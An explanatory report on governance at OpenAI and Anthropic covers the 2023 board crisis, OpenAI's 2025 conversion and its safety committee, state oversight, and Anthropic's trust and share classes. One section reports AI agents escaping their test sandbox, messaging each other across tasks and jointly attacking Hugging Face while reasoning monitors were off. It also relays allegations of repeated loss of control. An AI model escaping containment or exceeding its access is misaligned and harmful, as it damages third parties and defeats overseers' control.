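At least some employees signed the letter for reasons other than the value of their own shares. Campbell signed it because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. In an interview covered by Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman attributed the support to people who shared a mission. The signatures show that almost everyone preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse, but not how many employees thought the board was wrong about him.

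### Did any published safety claim rely on the board?

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was OpenAI's main published safety document for its most advanced model at the time. It described tests by outside experts, training that made the model refuse harmful requests, and monitoring of how people used it. None of this relied explicitly on the board. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that its nonprofit governed the company and could override for-profit interests. That was an assurance about the company rather than an argument that a particular model was safe, and the crisis gave readers good reason to doubt it.

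The safeguards described in the system card still depended on people to monitor users and make repairs. On Monday, November 20, almost all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave while customers continued to use GPT-4. Nobody could be confident that the safeguards would have staff a week later. That was a reason to reopen any safety argument that assumed continued monitoring, whichever side was right about Altman. Altman's return removed the immediate danger of a mass departure, so a review on Wednesday could have confirmed this part of the argument.

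OpenAI gave its board a role in its safety procedures only after the crisis. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published on December 18, 2023, the company's leadership would decide whether to deploy a model, and the board could reverse the decision. Less than four weeks earlier, the board had been unable to sustain a decision that Altman and most of the staff opposed. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly why a future reversal would hold.

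The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the events that led to Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024:

- The old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.
- The dismissal followed a breakdown of trust. It did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.
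- The directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, restored his board seat and announced a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The Decoder reported that Toner and McCauley objected because OpenAI had not explained how it reached its conclusion about Altman or shared the full report inside or outside the company. Outsiders therefore cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, and OpenAI's board had an interest in a result that let the company move on. The review also examined a personnel decision, not whether OpenAI's models were safe or whether a future board could halt a release.

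OpenAI's board began a broader review in May 2024, after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, had resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The board created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and recommend improvements. The committee would review Altman's decisions, but he was one of the four directors on it, which weakened its independence.

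In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. These changes strengthened the premise that an independent body could stop a release. But the committee, like the old board, still needed executives and staff to carry out its orders.

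### Three explanations of what went wrong

The first explanation is that the safeguard failed. OpenAI's founders had designed the board to put the mission ahead of profit, and investors and employees overcame it in less than a week. The events fit this explanation well, but they also fit a second, that the safeguard could have worked and the directors used it badly. The journalist Kara Swisher accused the board of "cloddery". Marcus defended the board against this charge, but WilmerHale's findings about haste and lack of notice support it. The directors had not secured the support of the interim chief executive or Microsoft, and they gave employees no example of the dishonesty they alleged.

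Directors could avoid these mistakes another time. A board that had evidence ready to publish, an agreed successor and a promise of support from its main partner would start from a much stronger position. But preparing in advance is also risky, because each additional person who knows about a planned dismissal could warn the chief executive.

A third account holds that the crisis was not about safety. WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's testimony that there was no single cause both support this view. A rumour linked the dismissal to a dangerous research breakthrough called Q*. Toner called that story "totally false", according to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's 2025 interview *Helen Toner*. However, some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews, and a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what it is told about those reviews. The directors' stated reason was therefore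 relevant to every safety decision that depended on them, even though they did not act because of a dangerous model.

If a safety argument relies on a board's power to halt a release, the resistance OpenAI's directors met matters more than their motive for firing Sam Altman. Employees and Microsoft might have yielded to published evidence of a serious danger, but nobody knows because the directors offered none.

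Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School go further in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, arguing that people a company appoints to protect its mission can harm both the investors and the mission. Their model is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's (Gioino, *Harvard Law*, 2026). When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

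In 2021, these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts followed, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings, and Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

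Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought that Altman could not be trusted to run the company safely, but he kept his job, the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers left. Fried concludes that the directors' attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it. He prefers letting investors remove the guardians, as a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can, because guardians who fear removal are less likely to go too far.

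In both cases, the guardians imposed losses so large that the people who bore them found a way around the guardians. But Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians, and one of those, Anthropic, has not yet faced a comparable conflict. Their conclusion about OpenAI also depends on what would have happened if the directors had left Altman in place. If he was misleading them, they would have kept their seats but made decisions on unreliable information. Researchers might have left anyway, since Leike said he resigned over the company's priorities, not the dismissal. Guardians who avoid any decision that investors would punish may also be least useful when halting a release would be most expensive.

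Toner defends the decision. When Nilay Patel of The Verge asked her in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, she said that of course she would. She said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Looking beyond Altman's character, she argued that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, things are already going badly, and that more people with different perspectives should take part in the decisions.

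In 2024, former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that even well-intentioned companies cannot be relied on to regulate themselves under the pressure of enormous profits, and that governments must play an active part. On their view, a better-prepared board would still need support from outside the company. For instance, a regulator with the legal power to halt a release would keep that power even if the developer's employees threatened to resign.

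## What did OpenAI's 2025 conversion to a public benefit corporation change?

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit still controls the company, but with narrower powers. Its board used to manage the whole business. The Foundation now appoints the company's directors, can block some changes to the company's rules, and can halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

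OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's control. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that investors had balked at that control after the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a for-profit company that would run itself, alongside a nonprofit that would fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could block the plan. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 and offered to keep the nonprofit in control. SoftBank had invested $30 billion, with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed".

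The table below follows the comparison of the three structures in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that had objected to the original plan.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit arm | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
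| Mission and profit | The mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; directors balance interests in others |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, because the nonprofit managed the business | Almost none | Covers the Foundation's use of its powers and 20 written commitments |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

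Compared with OpenAI's old structure, the conversion had mixed effects on what a safety argument might assume about the company. This is the right comparison for deciding whether an argument written before the conversion still holds, because that argument would have relied on the old structure. Compared with the December 2024 proposal, the outcome strengthened almost all of those assumptions.

### Who can halt a release?

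The most detailed public account of the new arrangements is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit. In return for the nonprofit's commitments, Bonta agreed not to object to the conversion. Paragraph 11 confirms that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

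The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, which no longer runs the business, so the committee needs a way to bind the company. Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments.

Most of this made an existing power more explicit. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the SSC, along with the full board, could delay a release. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. The memorandum did make that authority harder to remove, because neither side can end the agreement alone and a California court resolves disputes about it. Before the conversion, the nonprofit's board could have abolished the committee without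 telling any outside body in advance.

The scope of the power is less clear. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". It bases the SSC's general authority on a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published as of September 2026. The resolution covers oversight of both "model development and deployment", but paragraph 11 mentions only halting releases. The approval right may also let the SSC stop a training run or an internal test. An outside reviewer cannot confirm this without the resolution and the contract, so a safety argument about internal testing should not assume it.

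### Is the decider more independent?

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have a duty to balance interests, but Paragraph 8 exempts OpenAI's safety and security decisions from that duty. Under the company's charter, directors making these decisions may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a safety filter cost OpenAI millions of dollars in sales, the directors could not count the loss as a reason to switch it off. The same rule applies to members of the SSC.

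The mission can also be a reason to release a model. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A director who believed this could approve a risky release without considering profit. Paragraph 8 rules out profit as a reason, but it does not specify how much risk directors should accept.

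The rule is also narrower than the one it replaced, which put the mission first in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the new rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. The rule might or might not cover a budget for safety research, depending on whether the directors treat the budget as a safety decision or a financial one.

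The two boards also have nearly the same members. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI gives avoiding "fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap. But the Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, so most of them would be supervising themselves. The old board did not have this problem because it had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

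Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the separate duties of the two roles. The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors, but under paragraph 15 the board itself decides who counts as independent.

Shareholders also gained some influence. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but the memorandum does not give it the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the conversion closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes matched those stakes and the Foundation opposed a removal, the removal would need the support of Microsoft and more than four-fifths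 of the votes held by employees and other investors.

The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but a director who angered investors by delaying a model could now lose their seat through an ordinary legal process, whereas in 2023 investors had to rely on pressure.

The Foundation's own finances could also affect its judgement. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares later if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. Its 26% stake, worth $130 billion, valued the company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would mean about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this encourages the Foundation to favour speed over caution. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires, after 15 years, so a reckless release that damaged the company could cost the Foundation money. The size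 of its stake gives the Foundation a strong interest in OpenAI's commercial success, but not necessarily in releasing the next model quickly.

Overall, the conversion weakened the premise that the decision-makers are independent, despite the explicit rule against considering profit. Most of them now also have duties to a company with ordinary shareholders, who have a way to remove them.

### Warnings, funding and access to models

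Separating the company from the nonprofit created a new problem because Kolter, who chairs the SSC, does not sit on the company's board. Paragraph 10 gives him the right to attend its meetings as an observer, receive everything its directors regularly receive, and see any additional information they get about safety and security. These rights keep him informed about what the board knows, but not about a warning that a manager doesn't pass on. The premise that warnings reach the decider is therefore about as strong as before, and more explicit.

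Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this right to obtain its own technical staff, which would strengthen its oversight. However, the memorandum does not set a minimum budget for OpenAI's own safety teams or require the company to keep any particular filter running. A safety argument that depends on either would have to rely on the SSC to intervene.

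The conversion may have weakened the premise that access to model weights stays restricted. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property previously excluded artificial general intelligence, and Not For Private Gain reports that this exclusion has ended. Such rights need not include a copy of the weights, so the effect depends on the contract. If a safety argument assumed that only OpenAI's staff could access the company's most capable models, reviewers would need to check the contract. However, the company now needs the Foundation's consent to sell material assets, which would presumably include the weights of its best models.

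### Which later changes require notice?

The Foundation's rights come from Class N shares, which only it holds. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that can vote on directors, and to change its charter or bylaws in ways that would particularly harm the Foundation's rights. These protections last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up.

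Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to some of these decisions. The list of decisions that require notice is short and omits several changes that could matter more to a safety argument than those it includes.

| Event | Notice to California |
|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | 21 days |
| Change to the company's mission in its charter | 21 days |
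| Charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights | 21 days |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| Replacing members of the SSC | None |
| Replacing the chief executive | None |
| Weakening OpenAI's safety framework | None |
| Closing or dividing a safety team | None |

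If the Foundation replaced every member of the SSC with people who had never refused a release, it would not have to tell California in advance, because the committee's authority would be the same. It would, however, have to give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move the company's headquarters to Nevada.

The attorney general could still learn about a change of members at one of the regular meetings that paragraph 18 requires. Senior company staff must be available quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. But neither side is required to discuss whether the new committee would use its powers as the old one did.

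Any required notice must include all material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The 21 days give him time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. It also does not require anyone to look at test results, safeguards or a safety argument, so a safety review happens only if he chooses to carry one out. A lawyer reviewing the notice could conclude that a sale was fair to the charity and complied with its purpose without asking whether the buyer would keep the classifiers running.

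The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Delaware's conditions, which match California's on the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt releases and Kolter's role. The announcement refers to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could be broader than California's list, but does not mention an approval right or a 21-day period. Replacing the whole SSC might well be one of these changes, but replacing the chief executive is less clearly a matter of governance.

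### How supporters and critics judged the deal

OpenAI claims that the structure maintains "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, welcomed a commitment to put safety and security first, while Bonta promised to monitor the company closely. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, called the nonprofit's oversight unusual and said the deal gave its safety committee a "pretty active role".

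Other experts and advocates told CalMatters that the nonprofit's control was nominal and that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. Not For Private Gain judged the deal a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's previous control. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, credits the SSC with having "teeth" and asks whether it will use them.

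Most of these judgements are compatible, because it was fair for the attorneys general to compare the deal with the plan they had helped to stop and for the critics to compare it with the structure OpenAI gave up. Their real disagreement was about whether directors who also sit on the company's board would use their safety powers against it.

### What the SSC did in the first year

Late in 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever blocked a release, according to UNB. When he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, he said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition's report on the first year.

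This is the best public evidence that the SSC can delay a release in practice, but Kolter's account does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the conversion. OpenAI's management also accepted the delays, so they do not show what would happen if Altman and most of the staff opposed one, as they opposed the board in 2023.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, appeared to be approaching a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It announced new safeguards on August 18 and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Public accounts attribute these decisions to the company and do not establish whether the SSC ordered, approved or merely heard about them. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report,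 describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, the SSC at least chose not to block Astra's release in September.

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025, so the document reflected neither the conversion nor the model. It did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of two organisations, that the SSC belonged to the nonprofit, or that the committee could halt a release even if the thresholds allowed it. It also contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, although OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework. By then, the framework's description of who could stop a release had been out of date for ten months.

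OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The coalition calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new framework largely covers models it releases. Breaking the new framework can lead to penalties under SB 53. If the coalition is right, OpenAI could drop some of the Preparedness Framework's stricter promises without the same legal risk, and the memorandum would not require it to warn the attorney general.

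OpenAI also changed the staff and teams the SSC depends on. It split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the biological and cyber risk work into the teams that build its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable argument for the move, which is that a central team can collect warnings that nobody acts on. The move could still leave the SSC with less independent advice, because the analysts now work alongside the engineers whose models they assess. Several senior leaders left or became advisers in 2026, and the safety lead David Robinson resigned, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*. California's notice rule does not cover any of these changes.

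### New directors and Paul Christiano

The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards in July 2026. This increased the overlap between the boards. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that both men run companies that are major OpenAI customers, which could create a conflict of interest.

In September, by contrast, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

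In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He called these estimates subjective and said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment strengthens two premises, because he has the expertise to understand technical warnings and does not sit on the company's board. But if the SSC's four earlier members all stayed, three of its five members still sit on both boards.

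Christiano's appointment also meets Delaware's requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. It may not meet California's requirement. Paragraph 14 of California's terms refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and a newcomer does not qualify if "current" means a director in October 2025. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the two states but did not claim that it fulfilled the commitment on a second director.

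### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier points at which someone could have intervened:

- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
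- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

The SSC's authority over development might have prevented this, but the power to halt a release could not have, because OpenAI had not released the models. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody did, the fault was in reporting, but if the members knew and let testing continue, it was in their judgement, and better reporting would not correct it. OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of the investigation afterwards.

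The incident is weak evidence against the conversion itself, because models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different structures, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incident is stronger evidence that the SSC needs help. Its members are part-time, and as of September the coalition had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support their oversight, despite its right to staff and resources at no charge.

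### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

Other states reacted first. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the attack on August 4. California then opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served its own subpoena.

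On November 16, California sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and withheld details from investigators.

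The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It does not allege breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention that agreement. California probably chose these claims partly because they don't require it to prove what the directors considered, as a claim under paragraph 8 would. The unfair competition claim also allows civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for.

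OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them. If California wins the injunction it seeks, a judge could restrict OpenAI's testing directly, whether or not the SSC agreed.

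### The planned share offering

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the US securities regulator for a stock-market listing, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026). In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain said the offering was reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract would remain in force after the listing.

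The memorandum does not list a share offering among the events that require 21 days' notice. If the new shares carried no right to elect directors and the Foundation kept its Class N rights, OpenAI could probably go public without giving that notice. If the listing required changes to those rights, the Foundation would have to consent and notify California first. Either way, new shareholders could join a two-thirds vote to remove directors, so a safety argument that relies on the board's independence would need to be reviewed in light of who holds the votes.

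## How can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust be changed, and what would a change affect?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with no share in Anthropic's profits, elects four of the company's seven directors. A safety argument that relies on Anthropic's board therefore relies partly on the trust.

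The trustees choose their own successors, so the trust's membership can change without a shareholder vote. Trustees and shareholders can also agree to amend the trust's powers. Before the offering, a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees. The offering gave Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors probably can no longer use the override without the founders. The founders may be able to use it with the support of employees.

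### What the trust can do

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, after creating a special class of shares, Class T, for it to hold. The shares let the trust elect and remove some of the directors and entitle it to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's legal design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Unlike most trusts, it has no named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misuse those powers.

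The trust does not run Anthropic and, as NDTV Profit points out, cannot directly dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. To replace him, the trustees would need a board majority willing to do it. If the directors they had chosen refused, the trustees would have to replace those directors first. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Its example of the trust's role was making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully rather than rush to be first to market.

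The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Each increase depended on the passage of time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third to November 2024.

The trust was slow to use these rights. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in 2026. Kreps's resignation that May apparently left them with three of the six filled seats, so a single vacancy removed their majority until someone filled it.

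### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new members after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Terms last one year, so the whole membership could change within a year without any amendment to the trust's rules.

The trust's first five members were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment to the trust of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that he left in August to become Anthropic's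 chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three members.

The remaining three were probably Shah, Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* named Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Fontaine, a national security expert, as current trustees in September. KSL reported the following month that Shah chaired the trust. Anthropic's prospectus for investors still provides for five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

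Cuéllar's move raises a question about trustees' independence, because a trustee who hoped for a senior job at the company might avoid a dispute with its executives. The ban on trustees receiving shares does not remove that incentive. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

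The trust's expertise has also changed. Christiano could judge technical claims about AI alignment himself, but the three members named in 2026 are known for work in global health, economics and national security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the public registration statement, TheZvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees can ask for expert help because their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. Weinberg and Pau say that trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on safety.

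### Three routes to amending the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an amendment that materially alters the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route closed once the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders approves it, without the trustees' consent.

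Anthropic calls the shareholder route a "failsafe". It argued that the trust was an experiment and that nobody should expect to get such a structure right the first time. The required shareholder majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

Until mid-2024, outsiders did not know how large a supermajority of shareholders was needed to change the Trust. AI Lab Watch then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and published the clause. The commonly reported figures of 75%, later 85%, are correct, but shareholders could also change the Trust by passing three separate votes.

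| Shareholders' route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A single vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| *Or all three of these votes:* | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

Neither route counted the trust's own shares or preferred stock without votes. From November 2025, holders of more than 15% of the votes could block the single-vote route, but not necessarily the three-vote route. Someone who knew only the 85% figure might therefore have overestimated how secure the trust was. The founders were better protected, because holders of more than a quarter of the founders' stock could block the three-vote route.

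The certificate also required 75% of the directors to approve any change to its provisions on the trust. On a board of five, that meant four votes, including at least two from directors the trust had elected. On a board of seven, it would mean six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors. The trust could therefore block such a change as long as its directors sided with the trust. They were not obliged to do so, because directors owe their duty to the company and its purposes, not to the body that elected them.

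It is less clear how the certificate worked with the Trust Agreement, which governs the trust. Anthropic had not published the agreement when AI Lab Watch wrote about the certificate. Another clause of the certificate appeared to stop Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers at all while the Class T shares existed. AI Lab Watch suspected that this reading was wrong, because it would have made the failsafe pointless.

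The certificate could also change the trust's influence without mentioning the trust. A version from March 2025 let a separate agreement with investors require, for certain decisions, either the consent of the investors' director or the votes of at least 61% of the board. Three directors chosen by the trust would be only 60% of a five-member board, so they could have fallen short on those decisions, which may have included replacing the chief executive. This clause applied only while holders of preferred stock could elect a director, so the new way of electing the board probably made it irrelevant.

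### What the stock-market offering changed

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement. It made the statement public in October and amended it on November 2. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The company now has five classes of common stock. Its Class N shares have nothing to do with OpenAI's shares of the same name.

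| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and employees who own stock | One per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the majority of directors, with almost no other votes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company controlled by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
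| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

Class T, F and E shares carry votes but no right to profits. TheZvi reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

Class F is the most important addition. Before the offering, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to Weinberg and Pau, and Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. The Class F share adjusts to keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC on how to vote the share. A majority usually decides, although some decisions need more. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the pattern of Class A holders' votes. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder on most questions, but the chief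 executive cannot do so alone.

The offering also ended investors' right to fill a board seat that Anthropic had created in 2023 for those in its third main funding round and later ones. Holders of Class F and Class A shares now elect all three directors whom the trust does not, and the founders have a majority of that vote. Two of those seats went to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president of the company and chairs its board. Anthropic had not yet named the third director when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September.

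The old certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred shares with at least half of the total voting power. If that rule was still in force and covered newly created shares, the Class F share would have exceeded the threshold by 0.1 percentage points. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, so that the trust could react to a gradual transfer of control. Five days is also a short time for part-time trustees to take legal advice. OpenAI's agreement gives California's attorney general 21 days.

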